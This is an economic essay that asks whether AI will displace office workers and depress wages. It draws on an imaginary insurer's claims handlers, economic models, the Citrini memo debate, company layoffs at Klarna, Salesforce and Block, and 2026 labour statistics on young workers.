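Human time per claim falls from 30 minutes to 11.4. To keep total human hours unchanged, each 1 per cent cut in the price would have to raise the number of claims by about 8 per cent (ln(2.63) ÷ ln(1.126) ≈ 8).

Even that figure overstates the handlers' chances, because customers buy claims handling only as part of insurance. A saving of $3.91 is less than 0.4 per cent of the cost of a $1,000 claim. For insurance sales to grow 2.63-fold in response to such a small price cut, the elasticity would have to be more than 250.

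Software is very different from claims. Suppose a program takes an engineer 100 hours at $120 an hour, and AI cuts the human time to 38 hours, the same proportion as for claims. If AI does the other 62 hours' work for $3.60 an hour, the price falls from $12,000 to about $4,780. Wages make up nearly the whole price, so the price falls almost as fast as the human time, and a demand elasticity of only 1.05 would keep the same number of engineers employed. Demand could plausibly grow that much, because many companies still use spreadsheets where custom software costs too much.

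Growing demand may not protect jobs forever. In *Automation and Jobs*, Bessen (2019) studied two centuries of data on American textiles, steel and cars. At first, demand was so elastic that jobs grew along with productivity. Later, customers had most of the cloth and steel they wanted, so further productivity gains reduced employment. American mills weaving broad cloth had more than 300,000 production workers in 1958 and 16,000 in 2011, although imports explain part of the fall.

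An elasticity slightly above one may also be too low to protect jobs if AI competes for the new work. *Displacement Is Endogenous* (2026) simulates a labour market in which firms can hire either people or AI. Unemployment rose by 7.2 percentage points with an elasticity of 1.5, by 0.7 points with an elasticity of 4, and by 0.3 points with an elasticity of 8. AI did about a third of the work in every case, but when firms could grow, it filled new positions instead of replacing people in existing ones. At the lowest elasticity, reduced hiring accounted for more of the job losses than layoffs did, so the losses would fall heavily on people looking for work.

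*Helping People Choose Careers in the Age of AI* (2026) adds the condition that AI must be a poor substitute for the part of the job the worker still does. Otherwise AI meets the extra demand. Once the claims agent is 99 per cent accurate and a single handler checks a sample, the insurer would need 32 million claims a year to keep 100 handlers. Cheap handling might let it cover headphones, which aren't worth insuring when each claim costs $35 to settle, but it could offer that policy only because hardly anyone would work on the claims.

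### A doctor with a better rival

Claims handlers who leave insurance may find work elsewhere even if AI is better than they are at everything. The economist Noah Smith used comparative advantage to make this argument in the Noahpinion post *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI*. A producer has a comparative advantage in a task if it gives up less of other work to do that task than other producers would.

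In Smith's example, a unit of computing power produces $1,000 of value in a one-hour doctor's appointment, while a human doctor produces $200. The same computing power could produce $2,000 doing electrical engineering. Suppose the doctor would produce only $50 as an engineer. If AI sees the patient and the doctor does the engineering, the total is $1,050. If they swap, the total is $2,200, so the doctor keeps the appointment even though AI is five times better at it.

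The argument holds only if something limits AI but doesn't limit people. Smith proposed computing power, which is always finite and which people don't need to do their work. He claimed only that plentiful, well-paid jobs are possible, and he worried that data centres could take the energy and land that people need. When he republished the essay, he described it as a case for some legal limit on data centres.

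His critics mostly accept the logic but deny that it protects wages. *Why I'm worried about job loss* points out that people can have a comparative advantage in a few leftover tasks and still earn only a fraction of their present pay. *On comparative advantage and AGI* compares people to horses, which we still keep for pleasure but in much smaller numbers than before the car.

Smith's own numbers can illustrate the problem. Since one unit of computing does five times the doctor's work, a fifth of a unit can match the doctor. While a unit earns $2,000 elsewhere, using a fifth of it in the surgery gives up $400, so the doctor's $200 appointment is safe. But as computing power grows, the most valuable engineering projects get done and the next ones are worth less. If an extra unit earns only $500 elsewhere, matching the doctor costs $100, and no hospital will pay the doctor more than that. If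 it earns $50, the limit is $10. In general,

highest wage = computing needed to do the same work × value of that computing in its best other use

For a claims handler, this limit could already be very low. Inference for a half-hour claim costs $1.50, or $3 an hour. If the agent were as accurate as a handler and the insurer had already paid for integration, nobody would pay a handler more than about $3 an hour to settle claims. The limit would return to $60 only if computing became 20 times as expensive. Handlers would move to work that AI does less cheaply, if they could find it.

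Smith replied that the limit needn't fall, because a richer society finds more valuable uses for computing power, which raises the cost of using it for anything else. He may be right that computing will become more valuable, and chip rents did recover in the summer of 2026 as demand grew. But better algorithms have been cutting the computing needed for a given task by a factor of about 3 a year, so the limit on pay for that task falls unless the value of computing also triples every year.

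Further falls in inference prices therefore matter more for wages than for the insurer's budget. A tenfold price cut saves the insurer only $1.35 a claim, but it takes 90 per cent off the highest wage anyone can earn by competing with the agent.

### Wages when AI can do everything

*We Won't be Missed* (Restrepo, 2025) works out what this limit implies for a whole economy. Restrepo, a Yale economist who sits on Anthropic's economic advisory council, assumes that AI can eventually do all valuable work, given enough computing power, and that computing power keeps growing. He distinguishes bottleneck work, such as producing energy, which must keep increasing for the economy to grow, from supplementary work, such as hospitality, which can stay fixed as the economy grows.

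AI eventually takes part in all the bottleneck work, since a fixed number of people can't keep up with a growing economy. If all work is of this kind, output becomes

output = A × (computing power + computing power needed to replace all workers)

where A is the value that one more unit of computing produces. Each worker earns A times the computing needed to replace them in the hardest task they can do. For example, suppose it would take 100 units of computing to replace all workers, and the economy has 100 units of its own. Workers then receive half of all income. If computing grows to 9,900 units, output rises 50-fold and wages stay the same, so workers receive 1 per cent. Supplementary work is no escape, because firms would automate it as soon as it paid more than the computing that could replace it.

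Restrepo nevertheless concludes that total wages would be at least as high as before AI. A representative group of workers could always leave the AI economy and produce as people did before, so in a competitive market they must earn at least as much by staying. The proof concerns total wages, so claims handlers could lose while other workers gained. The proof also assumes that labour and computing are the only scarce inputs, and Restrepo concedes that it fails if the workers who left would have to compete with AI for land or energy.

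Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025) argue in *Discussion*, a reply to Restrepo, that the benefit to workers is "much less assured". Restrepo's comparison starts from an economy with no computing. Today's workers already benefit from partial automation, so his proof doesn't rule out a fall from their present wages. Thompson and colleagues also cite evidence that wages have fallen when automation took over workers' most expert tasks.

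Wages can reach this point gradually or suddenly, depending on what holds automation back. In Restrepo's model, wages adjust gradually if computing power is scarce, because firms must accumulate enough computing power before they automate a task. If nobody yet knows how to make AI do the task, firms automate it as soon as someone finds out, and pay drops suddenly for people who can do no other work. Office work looks more like the sudden case, because problems with accuracy and integration hold back its automation more than the price of computing does.

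### A race between automation and machines

Wages could collapse well before the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI), which here means AI that can perform every task people can. In *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, Korinek and Suh (2024) rank tasks by how much computing they take and assume that machines become able to do progressively harder ones. Automation displaces workers, but the investment that follows raises the remaining workers' pay by giving them more machines to work with. The paper simulates four scenarios of how these opposing effects change wages.

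| Scenario | Pace of automation | Wages |
|---|---|---|
| Business as usual | 1% of the remaining tasks each year | Rise with output, at about 2% a year |
| Baseline AGI | All tasks within 20 years | Rise slightly, then collapse |
| Aggressive AGI | All tasks within 5 years | Collapse after about 3 years |
| Bout of automation | Many tasks quickly, with a long tail of hard ones | Collapse, then recover from about year 9 |

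Labour stops being scarce when the automated share of tasks exceeds machines' share of all productive resources. Korinek and Suh start with 61 per cent of tasks automated and 4.6 units of machinery to one unit of labour, so machines make up 82 per cent of resources (4.6 ÷ 5.6). If more than 82 per cent of tasks were automated before anyone built more machines, there would be more workers than the human-only tasks needed. The surplus workers would compete with machines, and everyone's wage would fall to the cost of renting a machine to do the same work. With Korinek and Suh's parameters, that is a little over a third of the starting wage.

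The bear case for office work most resembles Korinek and Suh's "bout of automation" scenario, which they illustrate with rapid automation of cognitive jobs. The recovery depends on a long tail of tasks that machines can't do. Nine years is also a large part of a career, so the recovery would come too late for many of the people who lost their jobs at the start.

Scarce natural resources make the outlook worse. When Korinek and Suh gave a fixed resource such as minerals a 10 per cent share of income, wages peaked after about 10 years even under business as usual, and labour stopped being scarce after 25. Barnett (2025), in *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level*, uses similar reasoning to put the chance of wages falling that low at about one in three within 20 years and two in three within a century.

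A simple version of Barnett's model suggests that limited land alone would lower wages slowly. If land receives 10 per cent of income, and the workforce (including AI workers) and its factories, roads and machines all grow 1,000-fold, the wage falls by half, which a doubling of productivity would offset. If the workforce grows that much but the factories, roads and machines don't grow at all, and labour receives 60 per cent of income, the wage falls by 94 per cent. The main danger to wages within 20 years is therefore that AI multiplies faster than the physical equipment it works with. Barnett also thinks that faster innovation could keep wages up for many years.

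Low wages need not mean poverty. *Life after work* (Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil, 2025), by the founders of Mechanize, a company with a stake in automation, argues that most people would become much better off because they have other income, such as returns on investments. But *Automation, Income Incidence, and Capital Accumulation in Incomplete Markets* (2026) notes that a small part of the population owns most company shares. A claims handler with no shares would depend on the state.

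### New tasks and work that needs a person

Automation has not permanently reduced the demand for labour in the past, largely because people found new kinds of work to do. Smith's examples are digital media marketing and dance therapy, neither of which was a job in 1950. *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* (2026) models an economy in which labour's share of income settles at about 40 per cent if no new tasks appear and about 60 per cent if new tasks fully offset automation.

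Wages can rise even as labour's share of income falls. *Automation and Aging in General Equilibrium* (2026) finds that if AI substitutes for labour moderately well, wages rise, but more slowly than output. If AI becomes a close enough substitute, both wages and labour's share fall.

New jobs help workers only if AI can't do them too. Korinek and Suh argue that new jobs merely recombine old mental operations. Writing instructions for AI, for instance, requires deciding what one wants, drafting, reading the result and trying again, all of which people did long before chatbots. An AI system that can perform each operation may therefore be able to do a new job as soon as it exists. The power loom, by contrast, could not do other work, such as bookkeeping. But the argument assumes that a system that can perform every operation can do the whole job, and Andon Labs' shops are some evidence against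 that.

Jobs are safer where customers want a person to do the work. Thompson and colleagues give the example of athletes, whom spectators pay to watch struggle. *What remains scarce after AGI* (2026), an interview with the economists Alex Imas and Phil Trammell, raises the possibility that the "relational sector" will stay scarce. Restrepo is sceptical even about therapists. He asks whether a patient would insist on a person when an AI system could imitate the world's best therapists, know the patient perfectly and be available at any hour. Some patients surely would, but perhaps not if a human therapist cost ten times as much.

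Society can also reserve jobs for people. Korinek and Suh call these "nostalgic jobs" and give priests and judges as examples. In their model, wages keep growing if there are enough of these jobs, even when machines could do everything.

The question is whether customers would buy enough human work. The 62 handlers who leave the insurer cost it $5.95 million a year, but after integration it saves only $1.25 million. If the insurer passed all its savings on to customers and they spent every dollar on tutors, carers and musicians, the money would pay for 13 jobs at the handlers' old cost. Any other jobs would have to come from the remaining $4.70 million, which the insurer now pays to other people.

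### Where the handlers' pay goes

Whether layoffs shrink the whole economy depends on what the people who gain from them do with the money. Two years before the Citrini memo, *The recessionary pressures of generative AI* (2024) suggested that modest use of AI lowers prices and creates jobs, but that beyond some threshold a downward spiral begins, in which lost wages reduce demand and cause further job losses.

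Citadel Securities replied to the memo with an identity from national accounting:

output = consumption + investment + government spending + net exports

The two sides are equal by definition. Everything an economy produces counts as somebody's purchase, and a company's unsold goods count as its own investment in inventory. If measured output rises, at least one item on the right must rise. An economy can't produce more while total spending falls, so "ghost GDP" is impossible if it means output that nobody buys.

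Under the accounting identity, output can rise while households buy less. Suppose output is 100 and consumption falls from 70 to 65, while investment in data centres raises total investment from 18 to 25. Output is then 102. A recession is also possible. AI might raise what companies could produce to 110, but if customers buy only 95, companies will cut production to 95. The memo's sequence of healthy output followed by a recession is therefore consistent with the identity.

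Citadel Securities also made a stronger, economic argument. Companies can invest their profits or pay them to shareholders, governments can tax and spend them, and lower prices leave customers with more to spend. The firm argued that a slump would last only if AI replaced nearly all labour while investment opportunities disappeared and governments failed to respond. Those conditions are reasonable for a permanent slump, but a recession of a year or two requires much less, because spending only has to fall faster than new spending replaces it.

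The insurer's accounts show where the money once spent on its former employees' pay now goes each year. The right-hand column is for the case where the insurer has stopped checking every claim and kept one handler to check a sample.

| Who receives the money | Agent right 80% of the time | Agent right 99% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| AI provider, for tokens | $0.48 million | $0.48 million |
| People who integrate and maintain the system | $2.33 million | $2.33 million |
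| Claimants, through extra errors | $1.89 million | – |
| The insurer's owners or customers | $1.25 million | $6.69 million |
| Total pay that handlers lose | $5.95 million | $9.50 million |

Under the identity, every dollar becomes someone else's income. But suppose handlers, engineers and claimants spend 90 cents of each dollar they receive, while the AI provider and the insurer's owners spend or invest 50 cents. If the owners keep the cost savings, spending falls by $0.69 million in the left-hand column and by $2.87 million in the right-hand one. The fall is larger with the better agent because owners receive most of the money. If competition forces the insurer to pass its savings on to customers who also spend 90 cents of each dollar, spending falls by only $0.19 million, even with the better agent. The spiral is therefore most dangerous where companies have little competition and nothing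 to invest in.

Investment alone could fill the gap only if it grew a great deal. In February 2026 companies were investing about $650 billion a year in AI, according to Citadel Securities. If ten million people who each cost $96,000 a year to employ lost their jobs, $960 billion a year would move from pay to other incomes. Only investment beyond the current $650 billion would offset the loss, since today's economy already includes that amount.

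Households' savings affect how quickly lost income reduces spending. *Automation, Income Incidence, and Capital Accumulation in Incomplete Markets* finds that households near their borrowing limit cut spending most when they lose income. Workers in the jobs most exposed to AI earn $33 an hour, compared with $20 in the least exposed jobs, so many have savings that would delay a cut in spending. They also tend to have large debts, which make the eventual cut deeper. Suppose a handler takes home $6,000 a month and pays $1,800 on a mortgage. If a new job reduces the handler's take-home pay by 40 per cent, the money left after the mortgage drops from $4,200 to $1,800, or by 57 per cent.

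Falling prices would help the handler buy groceries but wouldn't reduce the mortgage. If wages fall along with prices, as a reader of the memo expected, debts become harder to repay. This debt problem is the most plausible part of the Citrini scenario, because defaults can force lenders to cut credit even to households and companies that AI hasn't harmed.

### Why companies might automate too much

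*The AI Layoff Trap* (Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas, 2026) explains why companies would continue layoffs to the point of hurting demand, even though their sales depend on wages. An insurer that dismisses a claims handler saves the whole salary. The handler then spends less, but mostly at other businesses, such as the supermarket, the garage and the cinema, so the insurer loses hardly any sales.

In their model, several identical firms each choose what share of their tasks to automate. The best choice for one firm acting alone is

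share automated = (s − ℓ ÷ N) ÷ k

where s is the saving on each automated task, ℓ the spending that the firms' market loses when a worker loses that task, N the number of firms, and k a measure of how quickly integration gets harder. If the firms could agree on the share that earned them the most in total, it would be (s − ℓ) ÷ k. Each firm counts only its own part of the lost spending, so it automates more.

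If a task costs $30 by hand and $9 with AI, automating it saves a firm $21. The displaced worker replaces 30 per cent of the lost $30 and would have spent half of the remaining $21 in this market, so the market loses $10.50 in sales. With seven firms, the one that automates bears only $1.50 of that loss. If k is $30, each firm automates 65 per cent of its tasks, although all seven would earn more if each automated 35 per cent. Firms that foresee this still automate too much, because holding back lowers a firm's own profit whatever its rivals do.

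The paper's most dramatic result is a trap in which every firm automates everything and ends up poorer than if none had automated anything. This can happen if integration is free and the saving on a task is smaller than the lost spending, which in this example means AI must cost more than $19.50 a task. The lost spending can never exceed the worker's $30, so this version of the trap can't happen when AI is nearly free. The owners then gain from automation even after losing some customers.

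Firms still automate too much when AI is cheaper, but they lose less profit by doing so. If AI costs $1.50 a task instead of $9, each firm automates 90 per cent of its tasks, while 60 per cent would be best for all of them. The gap is still 30 percentage points. At $9, competition destroys about three quarters of the profit firms could have gained from automating, but at $1.50 only a quarter. Workers do worse with the cheaper AI because more of them lose their jobs. The gap widens if AI also produces more per task than a person, because each firm then automates more in the hope of taking customers from its rivals, and their efforts cancel out.

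The model exaggerates the danger in some ways. Its basic version assumes that owners spend none of their profits in the market. If AI costs $9 a task, the problem disappears when owners spend half of the saving in that market, and at $1.50 a task 37 per cent is enough. Production also never falls in the basic version, because firms sell the same quantity at a lower price, so much of what they lose is a gain for their customers. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas argue that a model with several industries would show a larger problem, because layoffs in one industry reduce sales in all the others. But owners who buy nothing in one industry may spend their profits in another. The paper gives a good reason why companies won't restrain themselves, but its grounds for expecting a collapse are much weaker.

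### What governments and central banks can do

A central bank can respond to a fall in spending by cutting interest rates. Cheaper production would make this easier by holding down inflation, although Citadel Securities expected the rush to build data centres to push prices up at first. Lower rates reduce payments for borrowers who can refinance, but a lender may refuse someone who has just lost a job. Lower rates also make automation cheaper. The insurer, for example, could borrow the $4 million for its project at less expense.

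Governments can replace lost income directly. In 2020 Congress approved payments to most American households within weeks of the pandemic's arrival, so it would be unusual for a government to do nothing during a collapse in white-collar employment. But most people who lost jobs in 2020 could expect to return to similar work. People whose occupations had disappeared might need support for decades.

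Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas find that a universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone, would not slow automation, because a firm saves the same amount by replacing a worker whether or not the worker receives the payment. A tax on profits would not slow it either. In their example of a market with seven firms, a tax of $9 on each automated task would reduce automation from 65 to 35 per cent. But a basic income could still help a government prevent a recession, because it would keep people spending even if automation continued at the same pace.

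An automation tax would also be hard to apply. A tax office can count how many claims handlers leave an insurer, but it would struggle to decide how many tasks the insurer had automated when an AI agent drafts a letter and a person edits it. Taxing every automated task would discourage useful automation too, including the automation of work that nobody would have paid a person to do.

Support is harder to fund when the tax system relies on wages, a problem the economist Anton Korinek raised in a talk summarised in *The economics of transformative AI*. If a government takes 30 per cent of wages and 20 per cent of profits, it loses $10 for every $100 that moves from wages to profits, just as more people need help. It could raise the tax on profits, but companies can move profits abroad more easily than most workers can move.

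Countries that import AI can tax less of the gains from it. Athey and Scott Morton (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence, Competition, and Welfare*, model AI as an import and find that it may lower displaced workers' real wages when it is cheap, and that those wages may fall again if the supplier later uses its market power to raise the price. The workers' government could tax what a local insurer saves by using AI, but the AI provider's profits would mostly go to shareholders and tax offices in another country.

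## What companies and labour statistics show so far

Office employment has not yet collapsed. American unemployment stood at 4.0 per cent in November 2026, half a percentage point lower than a year earlier. But the bear case could already be coming true inside some companies without changing national figures. Under the bear case, headcount falls across whole business functions while their output holds steady or rises. At the imaginary insurer, 38 handlers would settle the 320,000 claims that 100 used to settle.

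A fall in headcount by itself does little to prove that AI has replaced workers, because companies also cut staff when they lose customers, run short of money or have hired too many people. Proof also requires showing that output has not fallen and that AI is doing the work, rather than contractors or overworked colleagues. Companies seldom publish all of this information for a single function, so much of the evidence comes from what chief executives choose to announce.

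### Klarna's shrinking payroll

Klarna, a Swedish company that lets shoppers pay in instalments, is the best-known case. In February 2024 it announced that an assistant built with OpenAI's models had held 2.3 million customer conversations in its first month, two thirds of its customer service chats. Klarna said this equalled the work of 700 full-time agents. It also reported that customers were as satisfied as before and got an answer in under two minutes instead of 11, and it expected the assistant to add $40 million to profit that year.

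Klarna also stopped most hiring in late 2023 and let its workforce shrink as people left. In November 2025 it reported 2,907 employees, down from 5,527 in 2022. Its revenue had roughly doubled over the same period, so revenue per employee had risen almost fourfold. The company has kept growing since. *Klarna wächst rasant* (2026) reported quarterly revenue of $1.01 billion and a smaller loss in November 2026, though profits fell short of expectations.

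These figures mix two changes, though together they look like the pattern the bear case predicts. Klarna's customer service agents worked mainly for outside contractors, so most of the people whose work the assistant took over were never among the 5,527 employees. Klarna's own headcount fell because of the hiring freeze. If a fifth of employees leave each year, a freeze shrinks the workforce by 36 per cent in two years, whatever software the company uses. Klarna had already dismissed about a tenth of its staff in May 2022, six months before ChatGPT came out, and it was preparing to sell shares to investors who were attracted by stories about AI. Revenue from lending can also grow without much extra office work.

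Klarna's service suffered for a while. In May 2025 its chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, told Bloomberg that the company had given cost too much weight, and that "what you end up having is lower quality". Klarna began a small pilot, recruiting people to answer customers from home so that anyone could reach a person if they wanted to. Total headcount kept falling, although many commentators called the pilot a reversal. AI was a cause of the change in customer support, but its effect on the rest of the company is hard to separate from that of the hiring freeze.

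### Salesforce, IBM and a bank that changed its mind

Marc Benioff, chief executive of the customer-management software company Salesforce, said on a podcast in September 2025 that he had cut its support staff from 9,000 to about 5,000 "because I need less heads". He said AI agents were handling about half of customer conversations, with satisfaction scores close to those for human staff. The company said it had stopped filling vacant support jobs and had moved hundreds of people into sales and other work.

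A month later Benioff put the saving from AI in customer service at about $100 million a year. That is $25,000 for each of the 4,000 jobs, which is very little for a support engineer's salary and benefits. Perhaps many of the jobs were in low-wage countries, many of the people had moved to other departments and were still on the payroll, or the cost of the AI system offset much of the saving. Salesforce also sells the agents it used, so it has a commercial interest in reporting that they succeeded.

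IBM's case is smaller but bears on the sixth premise. Its chief executive, Arvind Krishna, said in 2025 that AI had taken over the work of a couple of hundred people in human resources, but that IBM's total employment had risen because it hired more programmers and salespeople. The new jobs did not necessarily go to the people who lost theirs in human resources.

In July 2025 Commonwealth Bank of Australia announced that it would cut 45 customer service jobs after introducing a voice bot, software that answers the telephone. The bank said the bot had reduced calls by 2,000 a week. The Finance Sector Union replied that calls were rising, and that managers were offering overtime and asking team leaders to pick up the phone. It took the dispute to Australia's workplace tribunal. In August the bank apologised, admitted that the jobs were not redundant and let the staff keep them.

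The bank's own number should have raised doubts. If a call takes ten minutes, 2,000 calls take 333 hours, a week's work for about nine people. It is hard to reach 45 people, even with generous allowances for breaks and waiting between calls. The public learned of the mistake because a union contested it. A company without a union could make the same mistake, quietly rehire, and still be counted as an example of successful automation.

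### Block cuts first

On 26 February 2026, three days after the sell-off that followed the Citrini memo, Block's chief executive, Jack Dorsey, announced that the company would cut its staff from more than 10,000 to just under 6,000. Block owns Square, which makes payment terminals for shops, and the payment service Cash App. Dorsey wrote that the business was strong and that AI tools now let much smaller teams do the work. Block's shares rose more than 20 per cent in after-hours trading.

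Block employed fewer than 4,000 people at the end of 2019 and nearly 13,000 at the end of 2023. The cut took it back to roughly its size at the end of 2020, before most of that expansion and before any of today's AI tools existed. Overhiring alone would have been a good reason for a similar cut, and the share price gave the chief executive a good incentive to credit AI for it.

Block also cut staff much faster than Klarna. Klarna shrank over two years as people left, and its assistant was answering customers for most of that time. Block dismissed thousands of people at once, across many functions, expecting the remaining staff to cope with AI's help. The announcement is good evidence of what Dorsey believed, but the layoffs would become evidence about AI itself if Block's business kept growing for a couple of years without rehiring or a surge in contractors.

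### What the November jobs report could detect

National figures are not shaped by company public relations, but they are coarse. Carbonaro's *What the latest jobs report means for workers in 2027* (2026) reported that American employers cut 6,000 jobs in November, when economists had expected a gain of more than 90,000. Unemployment fell to 6.9 million people from 7.8 million a year earlier. According to Global News' *U.S. saw surprise November job losses as economists still expect rate hike* (2026), economists were struggling to reconcile the report with other indicators.

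A single month's jobs figure deserves little weight, because the Bureau of Labor Statistics surveys employers and revises its count as more replies arrive. Gould reports in *A weakening labor market* that the bureau cut September's figure by 57,000 jobs and October's by 21,000. The September revision was nearly ten times the size of November's job loss.

This limits what economists can detect from the payroll count. If AI eliminated 500,000 office jobs in a year and nothing replaced them, the loss would average 42,000 a month, less than September's correction. Unemployment would rise by about 0.3 percentage points over the year if everyone affected kept looking for work, and economists could easily attribute that rise to something else. But a collapse like the one in the Citrini memo would be impossible to miss, because the number of unemployed people would have to grow by more than half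 a million a month from now on for the unemployment rate to reach 10.2 per cent by June 2028.

Carbonaro cited a survey by the Philadelphia branch of the Federal Reserve, America's central bank, in which professional forecasters predicted average unemployment of 4.3 per cent in 2027. The Congressional Budget Office expected 4.5 per cent. Forecasters have a poor record of predicting recessions, but these figures at least show that few see one in the present data.

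The unemployment rate also makes the labour market look slightly stronger than it is, because it leaves out people who have stopped looking for work. The share of adults who have a job or are looking for one was 61.8 per cent in November, according to Money Tracker Daily's *Jobs Report* (2026). A year earlier it was 62.5 per cent, according to NAM's *Labor Participation Edges Higher as Employment Ratios Slip*. If that share had stayed at 62.5 per cent with the same proportion of adults in work, unemployment would now be about 5.1 per cent. Bill Adams, an economist at Fifth Third Commercial Bank, pointed to an ageing workforce and lower immigration to explain the fall. An accountant who gave up looking after a year of rejections would also leave the labour force, and the overall figure doesn't separate people like her from those who retired.

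Some details fit the bear case. Hourly pay rose only 3.0 per cent in a year, with inflation near 4 per cent. Insurance companies had cut jobs for 13 months in a row, according to Daniel Zhao, chief economist at the jobs site Glassdoor. A falling job count can't establish that insurers were handling as much business as before or that AI had taken over the work, though the two together would strongly support the bear case. Other office employers were still growing in October, when the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *The Employment Situation* (2026) recorded gains in professional and business services. CBS News' *U.S. labor market unexpectedly shed 6,000 jobs in November* (2026) linked November's weakness to high interest rates and inflation.

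### Young workers in exposed jobs

A study that follows particular workers in particular occupations can find effects too small to change the national total. *Canaries in the Coal Mine* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) uses records from ADP, which runs the payroll for companies with more than 26 million American workers. Its main sample follows the same firms every month from January 2021 to June 2026 and includes 3.5 to 5 million full-time employees. The study divides occupations into five groups by exposure to AI, using GPT-4's ratings of how far language models could take over each occupation's tasks.

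They found no widespread displacement. Between November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, and June 2026, employment rose by about 6 per cent in the whole sample and by about 4 per cent in the most exposed fifth of occupations.

Employment among workers aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11 per cent in the two most exposed groups and rose by about 10 per cent in the other three. Exposed young workers therefore had 19 per cent fewer jobs than if they had kept pace with their peers (0.89 / 1.10 = 0.81). By the same measure, the shortfall was 15 per cent in July 2025. Earlier versions of the study gave headline figures of 13 and 16 per cent, but they used a different calculation, so comparing 13 with 19 would exaggerate the change. Experienced workers showed no comparable gap.

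Young workers make up less than a tenth of the sample, and 57 per cent of them worked in the two most exposed groups. Even if AI caused the entire 21-point gap, it would account for at most about 1.2 per cent of all jobs in the sample (10 per cent × 57 per cent × 21 points). A loss of that size would barely show in total employment, though it would be serious for new graduates.

The gap arose because hiring weakened more in exposed occupations after 2022, not because employers dismissed people. Departures among young workers also declined, and the decline was no smaller in highly exposed jobs than in jobs with little exposure. The imaginary insurer could shrink in the same way. If it stops hiring and 15 per cent of its handlers leave each year, it goes from 100 handlers to 38 in about six years without layoffs.

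Employment growth also varied with how people used AI. Anthropic's data distinguish between having Claude do a task and having it help with one. In occupations where having Claude do the task was one standard deviation more common (roughly, those in the top sixth rather than the middle), employment of 22- to 25-year-olds grew about 10 percentage points less. The link was weaker for workers in their late twenties and close to zero for the oldest. Employment of workers over 40 grew slightly faster where people used AI for help.

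Brynjolfsson and colleagues suggest that AI replaces knowledge learned from books and courses more easily than knowledge picked up on the job. New graduates have plenty of book knowledge but little experience. For example, a young claims handler and an AI agent can both draw on the policy wording, but an older handler also knows from experience which repairers inflate their invoices.

### Is AI the cause?

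Higher borrowing costs are the obvious alternative to AI as an explanation for weaker hiring of beginners. The Federal Reserve began raising interest rates in March 2022, eight months before ChatGPT came out, and companies tend to hire fewer beginners when borrowing is expensive. Zanna Iscenko and Fabien Curto Millet, economists at Google, raised this possibility. Google sells AI and presumably has an interest in AI not being blamed, but the objection is reasonable.

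Brynjolfsson and colleagues compared employment growth across occupations, holding other characteristics constant, to test this explanation and others. The table shows the results for workers aged 22 to 25, from a sample of firms that ADP has served since 2018.

| What the comparison holds constant | Employment growth in the most exposed fifth, relative to the least exposed |
|---|---|
| Nothing else | −17.9 points |
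| Sensitivity to interest rates | −17.8 points |
| Remote work | −15.2 points |
| Share of workers with a degree | −9.1 points |
| All three | −8.0 points |

Controlling for interest rates makes practically no difference to the gap. The control is imperfect because it is based on how occupations responded to rate changes before 2020. Those responses were strongest in manufacturing and construction, so the control may miss how the 2022 increases affected office jobs. Still, the gap kept widening after rates had peaked, and excluding technology firms, which had hired heavily when rates were low, shrank it only slightly.

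Education is a much bigger problem. Comparing occupations with similar shares of graduates halves the gap, and with all three controls the estimate is too uncertain to rule out zero. Something other than AI, such as worse schooling during the pandemic, may have hurt young graduates. Or AI may be replacing precisely the work that graduates do, in which case controlling for education removes part of the effect the study is trying to measure. The data don't show which explanation is right, so the estimates with and without the education control are better treated as a range.

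Exposed occupations did unusually well during the pandemic, gaining about 13 points on the least exposed by mid-2020, but they have since lost about 30. Roughly 13 of those points reversed the pandemic gain, returning the two groups to their old relative positions by November 2022. The other 17 were lost after that, so they go beyond a return to normal. However, Frank and colleagues found that prospects in exposed jobs had begun to worsen before ChatGPT, which AI can hardly explain.

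ADP's clients may not be typical either. Between 2022 and 2024, the gap between the most and least exposed groups was 13.2 points in ADP's records. In the government's large American Community Survey, it was only 2.2 points, with a margin of error that included zero. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers*, traced the discrepancy mainly to education, health care and public administration. They also reported that estimates accounting for each firm's overall hiring became more sensitive to how they set up the calculation after they improved their data.

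Brynjolfsson directs the Stanford Digital Economy Lab and co-founded a company that advises businesses on using AI. The 2025 version of this study also made the team famous, so they have some interest in the finding. But most of the evidence against a simple AI explanation comes from their own paper, which is a good reason to trust the paper. The study is strong evidence that something has gone wrong for young people in exposed occupations at large employers, and moderate evidence that AI is part of the cause. Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *AI Economic Indicators June 2026 Update* (2026) describes a dashboard, run with ADP's research arm, that updates the figures every month.

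### Graduates, pay and the mix of occupations

Other studies of new graduates appear to conflict. *Graduating into Disruption* (2026), a working paper from the US Census Bureau, found that employment of the graduates most exposed to AI initially fell by 5 percentage points and their earnings by 13 per cent, partly because they moved into lower-paying industries.

In *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, Fairlie and Wu (2026) looked at unemployment in June, July and August 2026, the first summer in which they thought AI use at work might be common enough to matter. They used the government's monthly household survey and a difference-in-differences design to compare recent graduates with older graduates and with young people without degrees. If AI had hit recent graduates in particular, their unemployment should have risen relative to both groups. It did not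 rise significantly, even when Fairlie and Wu counted as unemployed people who said they wanted a job but were not looking for one.

The two findings are compatible. A marketing graduate who takes a job in a café counts as employed in Fairlie and Wu's measure, but her lower pay shows up in the Census Bureau's. The bureau also looked separately at the graduates most exposed to AI, whose losses an average for all graduates would dilute. And a monthly survey may reach too few recent graduates to detect a modest rise in unemployment.

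The evidence on pay conflicts more seriously. Edlich and Slok (2026), in *The Impact of AI on the U.S. Labor Market*, compared 321 occupations from 2015 to 2025 and found that real wage growth fell by 6.7 per cent after 2023 in those where people use AI most, with no detectable effect on employment. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found nearly the reverse, with fewer jobs for the young and little difference in pay. Their data cover only base salaries, so would miss any cuts to bonuses. But Edlich and Slok found the largest effect, 24.3 per cent, among service workers, and no significant effect among top earners. This is odd for a technology that mostly does office work, and suggests that something besides AI was holding down low wages. Edlich and Slok work for Apollo, an investment firm whose shares fell along with those of the Citrini memo's other supposed victims, so their employer has a financial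 interest in the answer, though it is not obvious which answer would benefit it.

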